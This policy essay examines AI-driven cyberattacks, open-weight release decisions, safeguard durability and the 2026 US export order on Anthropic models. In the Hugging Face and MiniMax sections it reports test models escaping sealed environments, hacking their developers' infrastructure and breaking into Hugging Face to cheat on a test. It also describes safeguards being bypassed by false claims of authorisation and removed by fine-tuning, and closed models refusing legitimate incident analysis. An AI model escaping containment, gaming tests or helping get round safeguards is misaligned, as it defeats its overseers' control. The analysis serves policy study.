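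The speed of attacks also changes how defenders must respond. In October Microsoft attributed a series of attacks with ARTEX to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Its agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and took over identities belonging to the software supplier ConnectWise to reach its customers. In several cases the group went from first approaching an organisation to holding privileged access in less than three hours, so an administrator who read the alerts the next morning would be too late. The FBI therefore advises organisations to automate the first containment steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards.

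The warnings took longer. The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August but didn't publish its first alert until 13 November. It then needed another three weeks to extend its advice from ARTEX to the whole class of tools, a change that Constantin (2026) highlights in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The first alert's delay of about three months was short compared with the time legislation takes, but still too long for the South Korean banks.

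### Hugging Face and the defenders' case for open weights

In the best-known example of an open model used in defence, from July 2026, the intruders were closed models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the models hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure to get out of the sealed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main platform for sharing open models, to cheat on the test.

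Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know what the intruders had touched. It first tried leading closed models. To analyse an intrusion, a model has to read the attacker's commands, the exploit code, and the traces of how the attacker controlled the machines. The closed models' safeguards blocked this material because the providers could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker looking for help.

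The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released the month before, on its own hardware. Agents built on the model analysed the full log without sending any of the sensitive data off the company's machines. They reconstructed the order of events, extracted technical traces that others could use to recognise the same intruders, and listed the credentials involved. They also separated real damage from activity that the intruders had staged as a decoy. Hugging Face said that this work took hours instead of the usual days.

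Safeguards can therefore block a defender who urgently needs help, and in this case the defender got around them with an open model. But the permissiveness of open models also helps criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the benchmark.

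The case is a weaker argument for publishing ever stronger weights than it looks, though. If a closed developer had verified Hugging Face beforehand, it could have allowed the analysis, and Hugging Face would have needed a model on its own machines only to keep the data private. Reading a log is also probably easier than carrying out the attack it records. If GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job in July, defenders may not need the next, more dangerous open model to do it again. Hugging Face also had hardware and specialists available, which few victims do, and its business depends on open models.

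Clem Delangue, its chief executive, drew a much broader conclusion, arguing that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and said that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos gave the example of a hospital, which cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Delangue's argument works when one defender's effort protects many others. If a researcher uses an open model to find a flaw in a popular program, the maker needs to write only one fix. But each owner still has to install it, and a hospital may first have to check that the update will not disrupt a ward. Papadatos is right about installation, which probably matters more for the next year or two. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences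 are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a hospital cannot let a defensive agent experiment on its own. The agency says in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can.

Papadatos's proposal to withhold future weights is less convincing than the account of the problem. It would give the hospital some time, but it would not remove GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer. It also would not have stopped the hacker in Addis Ababa, who did not need an open model.

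### Cooperation that needs no control over weights

Allied governments and companies can make attacks less successful without deciding who gets which model. The oldest of the groups involved is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier joint guidance from the five countries' agencies on how organisations can use AI agents safely. In June 2026 the agencies went further with a call to action, warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes them as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This forecast was accurate, as the rise that the NCSC later reported began in September.

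The call was only advice, and its results are hard to identify. When Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched the agency's annual report on 3 November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with making it faster to find and fix flaws. The call may have encouraged some companies to hurry, but no evidence links the fixes to it. Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws. This is consistent with the NCSC's warning three weeks later, which described attacks that used old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered ones.

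Many of the new discoveries come from defenders with early access to AI companies' strongest models. Under Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak, leading security firms and selected researchers use advanced closed models to look for flaws in widely used open-source software. In June OpenAI added Patch the Planet, in which the security firm Trail of Bits helps maintainers of such software. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found them, though this is unconfirmed.

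Of these arrangements, early access makes the most direct use of a closed model's lead. Unlike the Five Eyes call, it can be enforced, because the developer can refuse or withdraw access. But the developer also chooses the members, so a government with no AI company of its own has no right to join and little to bargain with, unless its software suppliers are in the programme.

Finding flaws faster is of limited use if the people who must fix them cannot keep up. The American initiative Gold Eagle deals with vulnerability coordination, the process of getting reported flaws fixed. In general, a coordinator passes a report to the software's maker in confidence, combines duplicate reports from different finders, and agrees on a date for publishing the details once a fix is ready. Models that find hundreds of flaws at a time make this work harder, particularly for open-source projects that depend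 on volunteers. A coordinator can organise the reports, but the maker usually has to repair the software and each owner has to install the fix.

The members of the international network of AI safety and security institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network has no power to inspect a developer or stop a release, so its members depend on their own governments to act on what they find. The most useful joint result so far on hacking by open-weight models is the test of Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes carried out on their own. China was not a founding member, although Chinese companies made every open model in that year's comparisons. The institutes can still test Chinese models once the weights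 are published, but China's absence makes it harder to arrange tests before publication.

### What middle powers can do together

States other than the superpowers have reason to worry about depending on arrangements like these. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, acknowledges that the leap in AI models has made middle powers anxious about their security. It argues from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger when they work together.

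The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI according to its own interests. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the paper (2026), complete independence is unrealistic, but a country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with a superpower, pool resources with similar states, or hedge by using several providers.

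Pooling resources among states looks like the most promising option for defence against hacking. A group of states could share the traces of an attack within hours, jointly fund a testing laboratory, or negotiate as a bloc with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their models. Open weights would make it easier to hedge against dependence on these companies, since the group could host a model like GLM-5.2 on its own machines and use it to investigate intrusions, as Hugging Face did. These measures wouldn't give the group a say in what Moonshot or OpenAI releases, but they don't require one, and they would help members even if other countries stayed out. Funding is the weak point, because members could split the cost of a laboratory but each country would still have to pay to secure its own ministries and hospitals.

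### The capability lag as preparation time

A closed model's lead over open ones helps defenders only if they use it to secure software before an open model of similar ability appears. Someone has to get access to the closed model and search important software for flaws, the software's makers have to write fixes, and the owners of affected systems have to install them. If all this is done in time, attackers using the open model will find fewer ways in.

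Defenders who could use Claude Mythos Preview from its announcement had about seven months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, assuming that the two models are comparable. If finding vulnerabilities takes two months and writing fixes takes three, system owners would have about two months to install the fixes before the weights came out. Defenders who began only in June, when Mythos 5 came out, would have had about five months. On the same schedule, their fixes would have been ready only as the open weights came out, leaving owners no time to install them first.

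Releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then use it against anyone who has not updated. A weaker model may be enough for this, because the hardest part of the search is over. Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploit in the Chrome test even when it had the fixes, which shows that well-built software can still resist attack, but many programs are easier targets. The Record quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse urging organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates covering all kinds of software. On 1 December, after two closed models had solved the hardest British test network, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

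The lag also offers no protection from attackers who can already use the closed model. Attackers got Opus 4.5 to attack companies by falsely claiming that the testing was authorised, and resellers sell access to people who don't want to open an account. Defenders can count on the full lag only for abilities that a developer keeps from the public, either by limiting the model to approved users or by filtering it well enough to resist such tricks.

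Small organisations can do little with the time even when they have it. A dental practice, for example, has no one to search for flaws and may not know what software its booking system contains. It depends on a supplier to update that system, and benefits most from automatic updates. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief* (2026), blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Five months is unlikely to be enough for an organisation that has put off replacing its equipment for a decade.

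Poorer states face this problem across their whole governments, and most are outside the groups that share warnings first. The targets of Vapor Panda and of the four groups that CrowdStrike studied included government bodies in Latin America. No Latin American country belongs to the Five Eyes or was a founding member of the institutes' network, and Kenya was the network's only African founder. These states can read public warnings, but those may come late. The FBI issued its alert on ARTEX after Vapor Panda's 11-day campaign had ended.

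Some systems will not get fixes, however long the lag is. The maker of an old hospital scanner or factory controller may have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, so the owner can only isolate the machine or replace it. The NCSC earlier forecast that, by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without current security updates. Other weaknesses cannot be fixed with an update. The FBI says that AI-assisted attacks often link several small configuration errors to take control of a network. Attackers could already exploit these errors without a new model, and the owner has to find them because the software's maker cannot correct a customer's settings or cancel a forgotten password.

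## Developers who test, delay or withhold weights

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders more time to prepare, and testing the model first may show that the weights should not be published at all. After release, no single decision can cover every copy. Before publishing its model, OpenAI trained it for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote rules for models it has yet to release. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, began selling access to a new model in December 2026 but withheld the weights and some of the model's hacking ability.

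### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a criminal would not need a data centre to run either. OpenAI had planned to publish the models in July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release by a few weeks for more safety tests.

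Users can train an open-weight model further, so testing it in the form its developer plans to release reveals little about what it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead trained gpt-oss as a well-equipped attacker would, a method called "malicious fine-tuning". They trained it to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. For biology, it practised on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. The researchers then ran OpenAI's usual tests for dangerous capabilities on the altered models.

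The researchers compared the results with the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches High in hacking if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The altered gpt-oss stayed below High in both hacking and biology, and it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. The researchers also found that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered version.

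This is a demanding test, because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. Its main weakness is that the result goes out of date while the weights stay in circulation. Someone can now run gpt-oss inside an attack framework that did not exist in August 2025, or train it on the outputs of a much stronger model. A developer that relies on such a test needs a result far enough below the threshold to allow for several years of improvements by others. The best open models may no longer have that margin. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released could break through a small company network without modification, and nobody has published a test of what it could do after training for misuse.

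### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is nearly the same list as in the European Union's code of practice. In each area, DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with existing models.

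| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against DeepSeek's risk limits, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a written finding that the remaining risk is below the limit by a sufficient margin |

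A new ethics committee at DeepSeek, with at least seven members, decides whether to release L2 and L3 weights. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

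DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and paid service. Every model intended for open release must take the tests without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, since people who download the weights do not get those filters (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is more realistic than testing the hosted product, but still milder than OpenAI's method unless DeepSeek also trains the model for misuse, which neither 刘 nor Yicai Global mentions.

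The tiers move as other companies release models, which weakens the policy. Had it applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model would probably have fallen into L2, because it was stronger at hacking than earlier open models but clearly behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. As long as open models trail closed ones by several months, DeepSeek will seldom have to use its strictest tier, however dangerous its models become. And now that K3.1 Pro is public, a DeepSeek model that hacks slightly less well counts as L1 and does not need the committee's approval.

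Fixed risk limits could correct this if DeepSeek applied them to every model, but the additional analysis begins only at L2. Neither Yicai Global nor 刘 reports a numerical limit for any of the four areas. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek has followed its policy, because the company records the safety margin internally and its own staff make up most or all of the committee. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Still, the policy gives DeepSeek's staff a named body that can stop a release, and it creates a written record that a regulator or court could later request.

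### What MiniMax held back

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax describes M4 as the most intelligent model it has trained, with 2.74 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Customers could use the model immediately through MiniMax's paid services. But its online repository held only a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming soon, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

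MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the version it sells to the public and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. Ma (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports MiniMax's account of the model's testing. According to the company, M4 found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape from a sealed test environment, gain greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

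Reports differ on which MiniMax model broke the encryption schemes. Ma reports that M4 broke modern schemes that had passed expert review and that nobody was publicly known to have broken. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) cites the *South China Morning Post* for the claim that an M4 model broke several algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency. But CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) credits a separate internal model called MIM. In November, TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) had also attributed such attacks to an internal model, and described the broken schemes as experimental. Submitting an algorithm to NIST does not make it a standard, so these reports do not show that anyone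 can now read bank traffic. They do affect the case for delay, because if only MIM can break the schemes, publishing M4 may not spread that ability.

MiniMax has given no release date for M4's weights. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), a software directory entry, the company will publish them after internal and third-party safety tests, which it hopes to finish within weeks. A few weeks can be enough for outside testing, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 showed. The delay may be no longer than usual. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, but did not present this interval as a safety measure, whereas MiniMax has made publication depend on tests. MiniMax may also need a licence if China's draft export controls of October 2026 come to require one.

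The delay may not deprive attackers of much, because they can download K3.1 Pro instead. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 and K3.1 Pro both score 47 overall on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. M4 scores higher on a test of work with large bodies of code (33% against 25%) and lower on command-line tasks (56% against 68%). None of these tests measures hacking. If M4 really can find unknown flaws and combine them into an attack, it may be much better than K3.1 Pro at work that the British tests of K3.1 Pro left out, and the delay would then deprive attackers of more.

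The risk also depends on which version MiniMax eventually publishes. The full model would give everyone the abilities that MiniMax now reserves for selected institutions. The weakened version would be safer only if other people could not easily restore the abilities MiniMax had removed.

### How well safeguards survive in published weights

A developer that wants to publish a safer model has to build the safeguards into the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model further afterwards to make harmful abilities hard to restore.

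Filtering training data has had the best results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text with material about biological threats removed. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering had little effect on their performance at unrelated tasks. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents.

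This method is harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that developers want their models to have. A developer could remove published descriptions of security flaws from the training data, but MiniMax says that M4 found new flaws without using them. If so, a model that has never read such descriptions might still learn to find flaws from ordinary code and practice.

To train a model for tamper resistance, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains it, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack gains as little as possible. But a real attacker can use a different method. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the retraining method could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. Gomes cites a similar 2025 finding from the UK AI Security Institute that a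 few dozen training examples could remove safeguards within minutes. Gomes also describes an earlier experiment that removed safeguards through OpenAI's paid customisation service with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

The open models of 2026 refused so few hacking requests that attackers had few safeguards to remove. MiniMax's M4 could test whether a developer can go beyond training refusals and reduce hacking ability in the weights. MiniMax says it trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them. A company using this method could leave a hacking specialist out of the public version, which would remove more ability than training the model to refuse. The model would keep its general coding ability, though, and someone with enough computing power could train the missing skill back in. MiniMax could find out how much training this would take by trying to restore the skill itself, much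 as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

### Whom withholding delays

If safeguards cannot make a model safe to publish, the developer can withhold it. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to ask when this does more good than harm. A laboratory already has a powerful AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups would use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have other ways to get a comparable system. They can steal the weights, train their own model on the system's outputs, buy access through resellers or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar.
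- Opportunistic attackers lack these routes and become more numerous when a tool is cheap and easy to get.
- Defenders, including software maintainers and ordinary organisations, may also find a substitute, but often more slowly than the sophisticated adversaries do.

In the model, each adversary or defender has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ (lambda) is the rate at which they find one. To show how the model behaves, Commey starts by assuming that λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Under these assumptions, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of withholding.

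When sophisticated adversaries have a higher λ than defenders, withholding gives them more time with the capability than it gives defenders. That alone is no reason to publish, because withholding still delays some of the harm they do and can stop most opportunists altogether. The model therefore also includes how useful the system is to each group, how many defenders it reaches, how much damage opportunists do, the wider benefits of open weights such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty for publishing, because nobody can recall published weights. A discount rate, ρ (rho), makes later harms and benefits count for less. Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 30% less than harm today.

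The condition for withholding is simplest when harm rises in direct proportion to what adversaries can do. Withholding then prevents this share of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the system from the first day:

share prevented = ρ / (ρ + λ)

Withholding weights is the better policy if the harm it prevents is greater than the net value of the other effects of release. That net value is the benefit of better defence and wider use, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall the weights.

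Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm with immediate access, and the other effects of release have a net benefit of 20 units. With Commey's values, withholding prevents 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.95), or 27%, of the harm, so it is better than release by 7 units. Now suppose adversaries find a substitute after five and a half months on average, the middle of AISI's July estimate of the capability lag. Their λ rises from 0.95 to about 2.2, and withholding prevents only 14 units of harm, so release is better by 6 units. The two policies are equal when adversaries take about eight and a half months on average to find a substitute.

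The answer depends heavily on the 20 units assumed for the other effects of release. If damage by opportunists made that figure negative, withholding would be better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. If the figure were above 100, release would be better even if those adversaries never found one.

Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which is reasonable for stolen weights or resold access but not for open models. When Moonshot publishes a comparable model, both groups can download it on the same day. Defenders then lose less when the original laboratory withholds its model, so the 20 units should shrink too. The case for release is strongest where adversaries rely on routes closed to defenders, and weaker where both groups are waiting for the next open model.

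In Commey's full model, large gaps in capability do disproportionate harm. Commey uses the model to compare four policies, including a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the system before everyone else. The table gives the results for the starting values, where a higher number is better, and for 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
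|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes makes less difference. A government deciding whether to encourage withholding would therefore learn a lot from measuring how much damage low-skilled attackers do with a capable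 model. The spread of ARTEX suggests that this damage could be large.

Safeguards do well in the table even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them, because they only have to deter people who will not make the effort to do so. In the starting values, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the system's value to defenders by 13%. Open models that refuse almost nothing are closer to the policy in the bottom row.

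MiniMax's plan for M4 resembles a defender-first window, with selected Chinese institutions as the defenders. A window helps only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before MiniMax releases the weights. With Commey's starting values, under which deploying protection takes almost five months on average, a six-week window succeeds about 24% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. If K3.1 Pro is already an adequate substitute for M4 in hacking, the window gives defenders no head start over adversaries. It might still protect against whatever M4 can do that K3.1 Pro cannot, but mainly in organisations that the selected institutions serve. Software maintainers in other countries would depend on MiniMax or those institutions to tell them about flaws.

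### Do restrictions push users out of sight?

Commey asks how long restrictions delay each group. Gomes, the adviser in Brazil, is more concerned with where people go in the meantime, and expects them to move to tools and providers that fewer authorities can monitor. This would be a serious loss, because monitoring is one of the main advantages of a hosted model.

The evidence for it is weak. Smuggled chips are a poor guide to weights that nobody has published, and the banned tools in the survey of cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites were public AI services. Employees who used them became less visible to their employers, but they had not moved to an unmonitored channel, because the company running the service could still see the traffic and close an account.

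Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that let people run models on ordinary computers. This growth happened while developers were publishing freely, so it is not evidence of what happens when they stop. If anything, it counts against Gomes's argument, since people can run these models unmonitored only because somebody published the weights. When a developer withholds the weights and offers the model as a service instead, anyone who wants that model has to use a service the developer can monitor.

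The attacks and investigations of 2026 provide better evidence. Resellers of closed models attract customers partly because developers restrict who may open an account. A reseller can hide its customers' identities, but the developer still receives their requests and can look for patterns of abuse. Hugging Face is a clearer case of displacement. When closed models would not analyse an intrusion into its systems, it moved the work to a private copy of GLM-5.2, where no outside provider could see it. However, Hugging Face was a defender, and it moved because of a safeguard on a hosted service. No study has yet measured how many users switch to other models when a developer withholds its weights, or how many of them are attackers.

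Displacement is most likely when a close substitute is already public, as K3.1 Pro is for many uses of M4. In that case, a single company that withholds its weights will lose users to its competitors without reducing what attackers can do. Gomes expects fewer people to move to unmonitored use if restrictions come with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, but would rather keep weights open and build the monitoring into the hardware that runs them. MiniMax plans to offer lawful access to M4's restricted abilities only to approved institutions in China. A security team in Brazil that needs those abilities has no such option, but it can download K3.1 Pro.

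## The US export order of June 2026 and the exemption for published weights

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence, whereas OpenAI and MiniMax had decided for themselves when to hold a model back. The government acted under export law, which normally governs goods and technical information that leave the country. That law let officials quickly restrict a closed model, but it exempts published information, so it barely applies to open weights.

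### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only trusted partners in the Glasswing project could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's filters. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials.

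The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

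Commerce gave legal grounds for the order but no details of the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers, which let the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported an order like this before, and the military-intelligence power is an odd basis for a rule that also denied access to Canadians. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

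The factual case also looks weak, at least by Anthropic's account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that older models found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests don't show what a better bypass might have exposed. But if the tests are right, foreigners could get the same ability from Moonshot, a Chinese company, throughout the ban.

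Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

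Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. All this took less than three weeks, and the new filter covered every user at once.

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. GLM-5.2 trails the best closed models at hacking by a few months. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as the market's reply to Washington, along with an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese one advertised as free of export-control risk. The order may well have prompted the advertising, but it did not prompt the development of the models,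 because a leading model cannot be trained that quickly.

### What counts as an export

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Part 734*, this covers everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain or derive from controlled American technology. Most of these items can be exported without a licence. A licence is needed only if another provision requires one, such as an entry on the control list or, as in Anthropic's case, a letter informing a single company that it now needs one.

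There must also be an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines this as sending an item out of the United States by any means, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export". Emailing a file of unpublished weights from the United States to Paris is an export, and giving the file to a French engineer in San Francisco is probably a deemed export.

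Remote use of Fable 5 is a harder case, because when someone in Paris types a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

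Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access may amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners in the United States but less so for users abroad, because the exception does not cover items sent out of the country.

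An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. If Commerce's reading of the law is upheld, it can restrict any American company's hosted model by letter within hours. No similar order could recall the published weights of GLM-5.2, even if Z.ai were an American company.

### The exemption for published information

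Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Weights that a developer puts on Hugging Face under the MIT licence are therefore no longer subject to the EAR, and nobody needs an export licence to send them to Russia or China. The Harvard essay connects the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

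A model whose licence forbids users to share copies would probably not qualify for the exemption. A ban on criminal use probably does not affect whether a model qualifies, because it restricts how people use the weights but not whether they may share them.

The exemption has two exceptions, one for some published encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can turn directly into a firearm. The firearm exception is the closer precedent for AI because it covers files that anyone can copy and that give the holder a dangerous ability. The Commerce Department could write a third exception for the weights of models that are highly capable at hacking. Congress could go further, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed in a 2025 bill to ban the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including open models.

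Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against such controls on practical grounds. A developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and a foreign buyer could still get a copy through an intermediary. Export controls also do nothing about criminals in the United States. The article proposes assessing each model before release, with independent oversight, and limiting only the riskiest to vetted researchers. It appeared soon after DeepSeek's R1, but its argument still holds. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, so an exception to section 734.7 would mainly restrain American developers such as OpenAI and Meta.

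A licensing system for model weights might be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any such system.

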